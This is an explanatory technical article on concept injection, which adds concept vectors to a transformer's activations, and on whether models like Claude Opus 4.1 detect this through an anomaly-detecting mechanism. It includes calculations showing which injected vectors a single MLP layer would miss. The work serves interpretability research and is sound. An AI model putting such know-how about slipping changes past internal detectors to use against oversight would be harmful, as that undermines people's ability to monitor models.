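# Anomaly detection as a mechanism for noticing concepts injected into a transformer's activations

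## How a concept is injected into a transformer

Concept injection is an experimental technique for studying language models. Researchers add a vector that represents a concept to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt, without changing the prompt's text. They then ask the model whether it detects an injection. In a fraction of these trials, some models say yes and name the concept, and they say no when nothing has been added. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reported this result in October 2025 and suggested that the models might contain an anomaly detector, a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what would be expected in context. Whether a model could contain such a mechanism depends on what its parts can compute.

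### The residual stream and the layers that write to it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and each token position has its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which carries information between layers but does no processing itself. A vector added at layer 37 is therefore still in the sum at layer 50 unless a layer in between adds its negative. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix to get a score, called a logit,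 for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). With $h$ for the residual stream entering a pair, and leaving out normalisation for the moment, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the computation as

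$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(h_{\text{mid}}).$$

Attention layers move information between positions, using many heads in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that position and the earlier ones. It applies a linear map to the residual stream at each of these positions, takes the weighted average of the results, and adds a linear transformation of that average to the stream at the current position. One group of matrices determines where the information comes from, and a separable group determines what the head copies.

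An MLP layer has no access to other positions. It applies the same computation to each position's vector separately, so anything it can use about the rest of the prompt must already have arrived through attention. The computation starts with normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Each neuron in the layer then takes the dot product of the normalised vector with its own weight vector (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then sum), which gives a single number for how far the input points along those weights. To that number the neuron adds a bias, a constant left over from training. A nonlinear function follows. The simplest is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones as they are. Finally each neuron multiplies an output vector of its own by the resulting activation, and the layer adds the sum of all these to the residual stream. For a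 plain ReLU layer,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot \hat h + b_i)\, o_i + c,$$

where $\hat h$ is the normalised input, $w_i$, $b_i$ and $o_i$ are the weight vector, bias and output vector of neuron $i$, and $c$ is one more constant vector. Everything in this formula except $\hat h$ is the same for every prompt. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

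Most current models use a gated variant. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron two weight vectors instead of one and multiplied the two readings:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{gated}}(h) = \sum_i \phi(g_i \cdot \hat h)\,(u_i \cdot \hat h)\, o_i.$$

The function $\phi$ is a smooth function similar to the ReLU, such as Swish, $\phi(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the first reading is 3 and the second is −2. Swish turns the 3 into about 2.86, and multiplying by the second reading gives an activation of about −5.7. A ReLU neuron could never produce a negative activation. If the first reading is strongly negative, the activation is close to zero whatever the second reading is, so activity along one direction can switch the response to another direction on or off. Shazeer's gated layers also have no biases, but a model can get the effect of a bias from any direction along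 which its input is constant, as Elhage and colleagues point out for transformers in general.

At equal size, the Swish version (SwiGLU) lowered the prediction error (log-perplexity) of Shazeer's test model from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models built this way.

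### Concepts as directions

Using a vector to represent a concept such as "bread" relies on a working assumption called the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, adding more of that direction makes the model behave as if the concept were more present, and the dot product of the direction with an activation measures roughly how present the concept already is. In support of this, simple linear classifiers recover many properties of a text from a model's activations, and adding single directions changes behaviour in targeted ways. There are also counterexamples, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Concept injection requires only that some concepts correspond to directions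 in this way.

These directions need not line up with individual coordinates. One could rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so no coordinate has a privileged meaning. Neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but in practice many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

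A common explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more if they can overlap a little. The blog post *How much superposition is there* measures this overlap by taking each direction's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other and averaging over all directions. The average is 0.14 for 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions. It is lower for ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the width of the largest open models the post considers. Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random would hardly reduce the overlap.

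Superposition causes interference, since a reading along one direction picks up a little of every other active direction. This is tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once and a nonlinearity can filter out small readings. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons with mixed responses can arise even in networks with enough neurons to represent each concept separately. But the geometry leaves plenty of room for superposition, and it matters for any proposed detector because there may be far more directions along which a concept could be injected than neurons in a layer.

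### Computing a concept vector and adding it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a simple recipe. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and record the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the last token before the model's reply begins. Do the same for 100 unrelated words (desks, gondolas, laughter and so on) and average the results. The concept vector is the difference:

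$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar h_{\text{other words}}.$$

Subtracting the average removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as being a request for information. Lindsey also made vectors from contrasting pairs of prompts, for example a text in capitals and a control text, whose difference gives an "all caps" vector. To inject the concept, one runs the model on some other prompt and replaces the residual stream at the chosen layer with

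$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. The layers after that point run as usual on the altered vector.

Here is an invented example with three dimensions in place of several thousand. Say the recorded activation for bread is (2, 5, 1) and the average over the other words is (2, 1, 2). The concept vector is then (0, 4, −1). The first coordinate, which was the same for bread as for the average word, has dropped out. Now the model processes a question about whether it detects an injected thought, and at some position its residual stream is (3, 0, 1). Injecting bread at strength 2 gives

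$$h' = (3, 0, 1) + 2 \times (0, 4, -1) = (3, 8, -1).$$

If we ignore normalisation, a ReLU neuron in the next MLP layer with weights (0, 1, 0) and bias −2 has an activation of max(0, 0 − 2) = 0 before the injection and max(0, 8 − 2) = 6 after it. The neuron then adds six times its output vector to the residual stream. If that vector raises the logit of the token "bread", the model becomes more likely to write "bread".

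*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) applied the same method to 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. The concept vectors at layer 37 had an average length of 4,664, and were usually injected at strength 4, which adds a vector about 18,700 long. Because the strength $\alpha$ multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model, the layer and the concept, the same strength can add vectors of different lengths in different papers.

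The cosine similarity between pairs of the 500 concept vectors averaged 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281. For random directions in 5,376 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.014, some twenty times smaller. Many pairs of concept vectors therefore point partly the same way or partly opposite ways, so injecting "bread" also moves the activation along directions that other concepts share.

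Lindsey warns that concept vectors may carry meanings for the model besides the intended concept. This is likely because the recipe takes the activation from just before a reply, when the model may already be representing what it is about to write about bread as well as bread itself.

### Naming the concept and reporting the injection

A model that answers "Yes, I detect an injected thought about bread" has reported that an injection took place, which researchers call detection, and named the right concept, which they call identification. Identification is easier to explain. The bread vector comes from a prompt about bread and makes the model more likely to write "bread", and a question about what the model is thinking gives it a place to use the word. Lindsey illustrates this with a thought experiment. If someone stimulates neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and asks what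 it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then complete the sentence with "love". The model need not have registered anything about its own state before writing that last word.

Answering yes to "Do you detect an injected thought?" is different, because the bread vector has no obvious connection with the word "yes". In the three-dimensional example, a passage about baking might produce the same vector, (3, 8, −1), at the same layer without an injection. Any later computation that used this vector alone would give the same result in both cases, even though the correct answer is yes with the injection and no without it. The rest of the prompt distinguishes the two cases, because a passage about baking accounts for a strong bread component and a question about injected thoughts does not. To tell them apart, the model needs to compare the activation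 with a baseline, meaning the activation expected without the injection. Lindsey describes this requirement as computing whether the internal representations are "consonant or dissonant with the rest of the context". The proposed anomaly detector would make this comparison.

A model can express an injected concept without detecting the injection. With "ocean" injected, one of Lindsey's models answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Researchers therefore score detection and identification separately. The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model reports an injection, whether or not it names the concept. It means little without the false-positive rate, the share of trials without an injection in which the model reports one anyway. To measure identification alone, Macar and colleagues begin the model's reply with words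 to the effect that it detects an injected thought, then check whether the model continues with the right concept. For a report to count, Lindsey's scoring requires it to come before the concept word or together with it, because a model that has already written "ocean" could infer the injection from its own odd text.

### Tools for examining the mechanism

Counting answers shows how often a model detects an injection, but finding out how it does so requires intervening on the parts described above. The experiments repeatedly use a few standard methods for this.

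Ablation removes one component's contribution, often by replacing its output with an average value, to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another, for example from a run with an injection into a run without one, to test whether that component is enough to produce the behaviour. The logit lens applies the model's final projection onto the vocabulary to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows which tokens would be most likely if the model stopped there. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it. A transcoder is trained separately to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at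 a time.

Researchers use transcoders because their features tend to be easier to interpret than the layer's own neurons. Macar and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B for most of their work largely because ready-made transcoders were available for it. A transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces, so researchers who describe a mechanism in terms of its features need to check it by ablation or patching in the model itself.

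## October 2025: the injection experiment and the proposed anomaly detector

The experiment was partly inspired by Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic released briefly in 2024 after turning up the model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, an article in Transformer, the model brought every reply back to the bridge and mostly seemed unaware of doing so. But when one user asked for an apple pie recipe without the bridge, it wrote that the bridge would come into view after 30 minutes of baking, then stopped and wrote "Whoops, let me start over". It could have caught that mistake by reading its own words, but Lindsey wondered whether a model could also detect the internal activity that led to them.

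### The prompt, the trials and the scoring

In the prompt, a user says they are an interpretability researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind and wants to test how well it can detect them. The user adds that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word. The model replies "Ok." The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so ..." The injection alters the residual stream at every position from the blank line just before this question onward, including the tokens of the reply, so the model processes the earlier explanation normally.

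Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 random words, such as dust, sadness and algorithms. He tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, at roughly evenly spaced layers and at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. For every combination of model, layer and strength, he ran 50 trials, drawing a concept at random each time. He injected each vector at the layer it came from. Injection at a given layer can therefore work well because that layer represents concepts clearly, because later layers can use the injected vector, or both.

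Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. It first checked whether a reply was coherent, which excluded garbled text and invented surroundings. Under Lindsey's grading instructions, it also failed any reply that denied having thoughts or the ability to introspect. It then checked whether the reply affirmed an injected thought and went on to identify the right concept or a closely related one. A trial succeeded only if the reply passed both checks. Trials in which the model reported an injection but named the wrong word counted as failures, so the success rate is a lower bound on the detection rate.

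### What the models reported

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at strength 2 in its best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Strength 4 worked about as well, and Opus 4 reached a similar rate. Lindsey saw no false positives from any of the production models, the ones Anthropic had released, in 100 trials without an injection.

The 20% is a rough figure. With 50 trials per setting, it amounts to about ten successes, with a standard error of around 6 percentage points, and picking the best of many settings inflates it somewhat. But chance is very unlikely to explain the difference from the control trials. Zero false positives in 100 controls is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. If a model claimed an injection 3% of the time whether or not there was one, the probability of ten or more claims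 in 50 trials would be about two in a million, and a success also required the right word.

Success depended heavily on the layer. Opus 4.1 peaked sharply in the second half of its layers, and most other models also did best somewhere in their second half, though not always with so sharp a peak. When the vector was injected into later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection, or reported one only after it had already used the word. In one such trial, with "amphitheaters", it first denied detecting anything, described its mental state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", stopped, and then reported an injected thought. Such a response counts as a failure under the experiment's scoring.

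The results also depended on the strength of the injection. At low strengths the model usually reported nothing, although some concepts also went unreported at strengths that were enough for others. At high strengths it showed what Lindsey calls "brain damage". It described a speck of dust as if it could see one, or wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and at the highest strengths the text was often garbled. Successful reports came at intermediate strengths, where the injection was strong enough to notice without disrupting the rest of the model. A missing report at high strength therefore doesn't show that a detector failed to respond, since the model may have lost the ability to answer.

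Some of the successful replies read like descriptions of an anomaly detector. When "betrayal" was injected, Opus 4.1 answered that the thought seemed disconnected from the conversation and that nothing discussed so far would naturally lead to it. When "dust" was injected, it wrote that the concept had a prominence that didn't quite match the context. These replies are poor evidence about the mechanism, because the model could produce such explanations without any access to how its answer came about. The prompt already introduces the idea of artificial thoughts, and the model's training data includes plenty of human writing about intrusive ones. Lindsey regards only the initial report and the correct concept as verified, and warns that the rest may be embellishment.

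Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, also had the best results. Among the others, performance did not track capability closely, and Lindsey told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line". Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made a large difference. Base models, which lack it, reported injections fairly often when there were none, and no base model's rate of correct reports exceeded its false-positive rate. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals. Some of these had high false-positive rates. In its false reports, the helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant". Other variants, including those of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, did clearly better with an injection than without. These comparisons can't show whether post-training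 builds part of a detector or only teaches a model when to answer yes or no, because the models differ in many other ways.

### Which vectors the models noticed

Lindsey compared five categories of concept, using 50 vectors for each: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as justice, peace and betrayal, and had some successes in every category. Differences in detection may not explain all of the variation between categories. At a fixed strength, a longer concept vector changes the residual stream more, so injections may have been larger in some categories than in others. A success also required naming the concept correctly, so a category could score badly if the model noticed its concepts but misnamed them.

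Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors. They had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, while concept vectors already gave good results at strength 2. Even at that length, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials, although the standard was easier because the model did not have to name a concept. A detector that measured only how far the activation had moved, regardless of direction, would respond equally to random and concept vectors of the same length, so the results are evidence against such a detector. They do not establish where the difference arises, because a model's later layers may respond less to random directions in general.

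Surprisingly, negated concept vectors were about as effective as the originals at strength 4, even though subtracting "bread" from the residual stream has no obvious meaning. A ReLU neuron that fires when the activation rises along the bread direction does not fire when it falls. A detector made of such neurons would also need neurons that respond to movement in the opposite direction, or to something else the negated vector introduces.

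For both random and negated vectors, the words the model claimed to notice, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, but points out that it may still have detected the injection. If so, a model can detect that something was added without having any usable information about what it was.

### Four criteria for introspection

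Lindsey uses the term introspective awareness for a model's description of its own internal state that meets four criteria.

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: that influence runs through the model's internals, and not through text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model has represented the fact about its own state before or while reporting it. An urge to say "love" that comes out as "I am thinking about love" does not qualify.

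Researchers know what they injected, so they can check accuracy directly. The difference between injection trials and control trials is evidence for grounding. To test internality, they require the model to report the injection no later than it writes the concept word. A transformer writes one token at a time and reads each token back before writing the next, so an injected concept can influence a report in two ways. It can change the words of the reply, which the model then reads as any other reader could, or it can act through the activations alone. On a successful trial, the text before the report consists of the same prompt used on control trials and at most a neutral opening such as "I notice". None of it mentions dust or bread, so the information that something was added must have come through the activations.

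The timing also limits where a detector could be for the first token of the reply. The injected vector cannot affect layers before the injection point until the model has written a token and read it back. If the injection changes the first token, the computation responsible must therefore take place in roughly the last third of the model. Lindsey made a related point in an interview for VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, calling the experiments "kind of on hard mode" because the model has to do something it never encountered in training, within a single pass through its layers.

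An early report shows that there is an internal signal. It is harder to establish that this signal represents the injection as an injection, as the fourth criterion requires, and Lindsey acknowledges that he has not demonstrated this directly. He argues indirectly that to go from representing "bread" to answering "yes", the model must have represented something further, if only that the thought was out of place.

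### Other ways to arrive at "yes"

An injection might push the model towards "yes" without the model recognising anything, either because the vectors favour affirmative answers or because they make the model less sure of its default "no". To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were factual ("Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?") and half were about the model ("Do you get tired?"). The rate of affirmative answers did not rise. At high strengths the replies became incoherent, neither yes nor no, but this did not happen at strength 2, where the main experiment had succeeded. This rules out a strong general push towards "yes". A weak one could have gone undetected, because many of these questions have such clear answers that only a strong push would change them.

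In another test from the same paper, Opus 4.1 was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation of the experiment. It answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Its reply suggested awareness of the injected concept in only 2 of the 50 injection trials. The rest of the increase might come from the model detecting an injection without identifying the concept, but it might equally come from a shift towards "yes" on a question the model already answered inconsistently.

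Derek Shiller raised a different objection in a comment on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a blog post about interventions that produce accurate self-reports without going through the state being reported. The post had described Lindsey's detection result as the one experiment that avoided this problem, because a vector for "all caps" has nothing to do with being injected and so could not lead directly to a claim of injection. Shiller disagreed, using an analogy. Suppose someone bets a playwright $1,000 that they can't work the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. The play includes a scene in which a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient say yes and then describe an aardvark. The "yes" comes first only to make room for "aardvark", without anyone having detected anything.

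A concept vector could work like the bet by making the model more likely to mention the ocean at some point in its reply, and claiming an injected thought about the ocean is an easy way to do that. This is plausible because a concept vector may also encode part of what the model was about to write when its activations were recorded. The objection matters a good deal for the proposed detector because, on this account, the model plans a sentence without ever comparing its activations with anything.

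In response, Lindsey added a control to a revised version of the paper. He changed the end of the question to "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice", which lets the model talk about the ocean whichever answer it gives. If the model had been saying "yes" only as a pretext for talking about the ocean, it would probably have said "yes" less often with the new wording. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials (18%), close to the original 20%. Nine detections are not decisive, but the result counts against the pretext explanation.

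A commenter on the same post proposed a harder test, in which the experimenter announces thoughts about one concept in the prompt but injects another. An urge to mention the injected concept should then make the model more likely to answer "no".

### The proposed mechanism

Lindsey discusses how models might detect an injection, which he treats as harder to explain than how they name the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concentrates on detection for the same reason.

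The model must somehow compare its internal state with the context, and he suggests it may do this with an anomaly detector, which "activates when activations deviate from their expected values in a given context". If $h'$ is the activation after an injection and $\mu(x)$ is the baseline for the prompt $x$, the detector would respond to the difference $h' - \mu(x)$. With a perfect baseline, this difference would equal the added vector, $\alpha v$. The argument depends on the model's "yes" being a real response to the injection. If Shiller's account were right, the model could answer as it does without computing this difference.

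Because results varied across concepts, Lindsey suggests that the mechanism may cover only certain directions, or a certain subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations). The weak response to random vectors fits this suggestion. The differences between categories of concept support it less, because they could also come from the length of the vectors or from errors in naming.

He then suggests that a single MLP layer in a transformer could, in principle, detect departures from one particular baseline "by dedicating a neuron to each vector along which to measure anomalous activity". Each neuron's weights would pick out a direction, and its bias would set how large the activation's component along that direction must be before the neuron fires. He gives no construction or neuron count, so the proposal doesn't establish how much one layer could cover this way.

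But Lindsey adds that the mechanism must be "somewhat more sophisticated than this", because the normal activation depends on the prompt, while a neuron's bias is the same for every prompt. This is a point about transformers in general, and his experiment did not test it. The main trials all used the same prompt, so a detector with a fixed baseline suited to that prompt could have produced the same results. Such a detector might also fire throughout an ordinary conversation about baking, but the experiment would not have revealed this, because nobody in that conversation asks about injected thoughts.

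The models had never encountered concept injection during training, so Lindsey concludes that the proposed anomaly detector must have developed for some other purpose, which he does not identify.

All of this was speculation, since Lindsey examined no circuit (a set of neurons and attention heads that carries out a computation) and deliberately favoured the simplest explanations that could account for the results. He also doubts that one general mechanism lies behind all the abilities in the paper. In another experiment, he inserted a word into the model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Injecting that word's concept beforehand made Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as intentional. This effect was strongest when the concept was injected slightly over halfway through the model, and it was absent at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts. He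 takes this as a sign of several narrow circuits. He told VentureBeat that for every result in the paper, he could think of "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that would allow a model to produce it. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* appeared in March 2026, its introduction still described the mechanistic basis of the ability to detect injected concepts as unexplored.

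## What a single MLP layer can detect against a fixed baseline

Lindsey did not write out his single-layer detector, but the construction is short. Suppose for now that the normal activation is the same vector $b$ for every prompt. To monitor a direction $w$ (a vector of length one) with a threshold $\theta$, a ReLU neuron computes

$$\max(0,\; w\cdot(x-b)-\theta) \;=\; \max(0,\; w\cdot x-(w\cdot b+\theta)),$$

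where $x$ is the activation entering the layer. The right-hand side has the ordinary form of a neuron, with weights $w$ and bias $-(w\cdot b+\theta)$. The bias has absorbed the baseline, so the layer needs no separate copy of it.

To catch negated concept vectors too, the neuron needs a twin with weights $-w$ and bias $w\cdot b-\theta$, which covers movement in the opposite direction. Now give every pair in the layer the same output vector $o$, an "anomaly" direction. The layer then adds

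$$o\,\sum_i \max(0,\; |w_i\cdot(x-b)|-\theta)$$

to the residual stream. Later layers can tell from the component along $o$ that something departed from the baseline. They cannot tell what it was, because the output vector is the same whichever pair contributed. For the name of the concept they would have to use the injected vector itself, which is still in the residual stream.

The neuron in the earlier bread example was a detector of this kind, with the baseline (3, 0, 1) and a threshold of 2. Its activation of 6 was the deviation of 8 along the monitored direction minus the threshold. A pair of neurons monitoring the third coordinate with the same threshold would have output 0, because that coordinate moved by exactly 2.

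With two monitored directions at right angles, the neurons are silent inside a square centred on the baseline. The sketch gives the number of neurons that fire in each region:

```
    2 neurons   |     1 neuron      |   2 neurons
  --------------+-------------------+--------------  +θ
    1 neuron    |   b: none fires   |   1 neuron
  --------------+-------------------+--------------  -θ
    2 neurons   |     1 neuron      |   2 neurons
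               -θ                  +θ
```

A deviation along either monitored direction activates a neuron once it is longer than $\theta$, but one pointing at a corner of the square can reach $1.41\,\theta$ undetected. Adding two pairs of neurons along the diagonals would turn the square into an octagon and reduce the longest undetected deviation to $1.08\,\theta$, so in two dimensions a few extra neurons nearly solve the problem.

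### Counting neurons in Gemma 3 27B

In a real model the corners are much further away. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists the components of Gemma 3 27B, where each MLP layer has 21,504 neurons, four for each of the residual stream's 5,376 dimensions. Monitoring 5,376 orthogonal directions on both sides takes 10,752 neurons, half the layer. The silent region is a cube in 5,376 dimensions, and its corners lie $\sqrt{5376}\,\theta$, or about $73\,\theta$, from the baseline. An injected vector spread evenly over all the monitored directions could be about 73 times as long as the threshold without activating any neuron.

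A layer could use fewer neurons, but it would miss larger deviations in some directions. In two dimensions, three neurons can enclose the baseline in an equilateral triangle with corners $2\,\theta$ away. In 5,376 dimensions, enclosing the baseline takes at least 5,377 neurons, and the corners of the most regular such shape are $5{,}376\,\theta$ away. With fewer neurons than that, a vector can grow without limit in some direction and never be detected.

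The layer also performs other computations, so half of its neurons is a large share to use for detecting an event that never occurred in training. The count so far also covers only one set of perpendicular directions.

### Separate alarms and pooled evidence

The threshold cannot be arbitrarily low, because activations vary even without an injection. Suppose this ordinary variation around $b$ is normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions, and that the detector may raise a false alarm on 1% of inputs in total. The table gives the length, in standard deviations, that an injected vector needs for the detector to catch it half the time. These numbers illustrate how such detectors scale, but they are not estimates for Gemma, whose activations do not fit these assumptions.

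| Detector | Injected vector | Length caught half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Along its direction | 2.3 |
| 10,752 neurons, each with its own threshold | Along one monitored direction | 4.8 |
| 10,752 neurons, each with its own threshold | In a random direction | 54 |
| Same neurons without thresholds, responses summed | In a random direction | 16 |
| Same neurons without thresholds, responses summed | Along one monitored direction | 104 |

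A single neuron can use a threshold of 2.33, which a standard normal variable exceeds 1% of the time. A deviation of that length raises the neuron's average reading to the threshold, so it fires on half the trials. Keeping the false-alarm rate of the full bank at 1% requires a rate of about one in a million for each neuron, which raises the threshold to 4.77. The threshold only roughly doubles with ten thousand times as many neurons because the tail of a normal distribution falls off so quickly.

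Most of the cost comes from not knowing the direction. A random vector of length $L$ has a typical component of only $L/73$ along each monitored direction. Added to the noise, it raises the standard deviation of every reading from 1 to $\sqrt{1+L^2/5376}$. The bank catches half of such vectors when

$$\left[1-2Q\!\left(\frac{4.77}{\sqrt{1+L^2/5376}}\right)\right]^{5376}=\frac12,$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The solution is $L\approx 54$. Spending the rest of the layer on a second, rotated set of directions would lower this only to about 52.

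Separate thresholds do badly here because they discard nearly all the evidence. At length 16, a random vector shifts each reading by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is far too little to detect with any one neuron, but it shifts all 5,376 readings. Suppose each pair has a threshold of zero and outputs $|w_i\cdot(x-b)|$. Without an injection, the sum over all pairs averages 4,289 with a standard deviation of 44, so it exceeds 4,392 about 1% of the time. A random vector of length 16 raises the average to that level.

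When the direction is unknown, pooling therefore works at less than a third of the vector length that separate alarms require in this example. The gap grows with the width of the model, since the required length rises roughly as the square root of the dimension for separate alarms and as its fourth root for pooling. But pooling needs a threshold after the sum, so one layer of ReLU neurons can gather the evidence but a later step has to apply the threshold. That step could be another layer, or just the balance between the logits for "yes" and "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a broadly similar arrangement in Gemma 3 27B, where later features combine many weak signals.

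Pooling is poor at detecting a vector that lies entirely along one monitored direction. Such a vector affects only one of the 5,376 terms, so it has to be 104 standard deviations long to stand out in the sum (last row of the table). Separate alarms for particular concepts would therefore work better than a pool when those concepts are likely to be injected, but not when there is no way to predict the injection.

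Lindsey's suggestion of a monitored subspace falls between the two. Pooling over 500 dimensions takes only 1,000 neurons and detects a typical vector inside the subspace at a length of about 9. A random vector from the full space has less than a third of its length inside the subspace, so it would need a length of about 30 to be detected. Both this detector and a bank of alarms for particular concepts would respond weakly to random vectors, as Opus 4.1 did, so we can't distinguish the two designs from the weak response alone.

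Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the best weights take this into account. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, a study that trained models to detect injections, derive the best detector for a known concept vector $v$ when the variation is normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the table of variances and correlations between coordinates). With the fixed baseline $b$ in place of their prompt-dependent one, the detector compares

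$$s=v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-b)$$

with a threshold. For an injection of strength $\alpha$, the signal is $\alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$ standard deviations of the noise. This is still a weighted sum followed by a threshold, so a single neuron can compute it. Monitoring many concepts takes what they call a bank of linear templates, which is the neuron-per-direction detector with better weights.

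A small invented example shows how much the weights matter. Let $v=(1,1)$, with a noise variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. A neuron with weights $v$ gets a signal of only $0.2\,\alpha$ standard deviations, because most of the noise comes from the first coordinate. The best weights, $(0.01, 1)$, nearly ignore that coordinate and raise the signal to $1.0\,\alpha$. How easily a layer can detect a concept thus depends on how much activations normally vary along the concept's direction, as well as on the length of the vector. That alone could make some concepts harder to detect than others at the same strength. A fixed baseline also makes detection harder in practice, because all differences between prompts count as noise.

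### More concepts than dimensions

A bank of perpendicular alarms detects injections along the directions it monitors more reliably than injections along other directions. Under superposition, most concepts cannot lie along the monitored directions. If a concept's direction has no special relation to them, the bank would respond to it much as it would to a random vector. To detect every concept as reliably as a monitored direction, the layer would need a pair of neurons for each concept.

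*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites an estimate of about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which the researchers who found them thought was probably orders of magnitude too low. Detecting twelve million concepts with two neurons each would take 24 million neurons, eighteen times as many as there are in all 62 MLP layers of Gemma 3 27B. False alarms would be a much smaller problem, because dividing the 1% false-alarm rate among that many neurons would raise the threshold in the earlier calculation only from 4.8 to about 6.1.

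The other difficulty is interference, because the traces of other active concepts in a neuron's reading can add up to a false alarm. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, works out how much room this takes if the concepts have random directions. For $m$ concepts of which $k$ are active, each with a strength of at most 1, the interference on every reading stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the dimension $d$ satisfies

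$$d\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

This version ignores other noise. With Gemma's 5,376 dimensions, twelve million concepts and a 1% chance of failure, the interference stays below half the strength of a concept as long as no more than 31 concepts are active. Doubling the total number of concepts would lower this limit only to 30, so the main constraint on a fixed threshold is how many concepts are active at once. The guarantee covers typical combinations of concepts. For the readings to be accurate for every possible combination of $k$ concepts, the dimension would need to grow nearly as the square of $k$.

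The formula is somewhat conservative for random directions but far too optimistic for the concept vectors that researchers inject. In Gemma 3 27B, these vectors overlap so much that one ordinary active concept can shift the reading for another by a quarter of its own strength. The overlap also helps, because a neuron that monitors one concept partly covers others that overlap with it. A layer might therefore cover many related concepts with relatively few neurons, but it might also have trouble telling an injection from a normal mention of something related.

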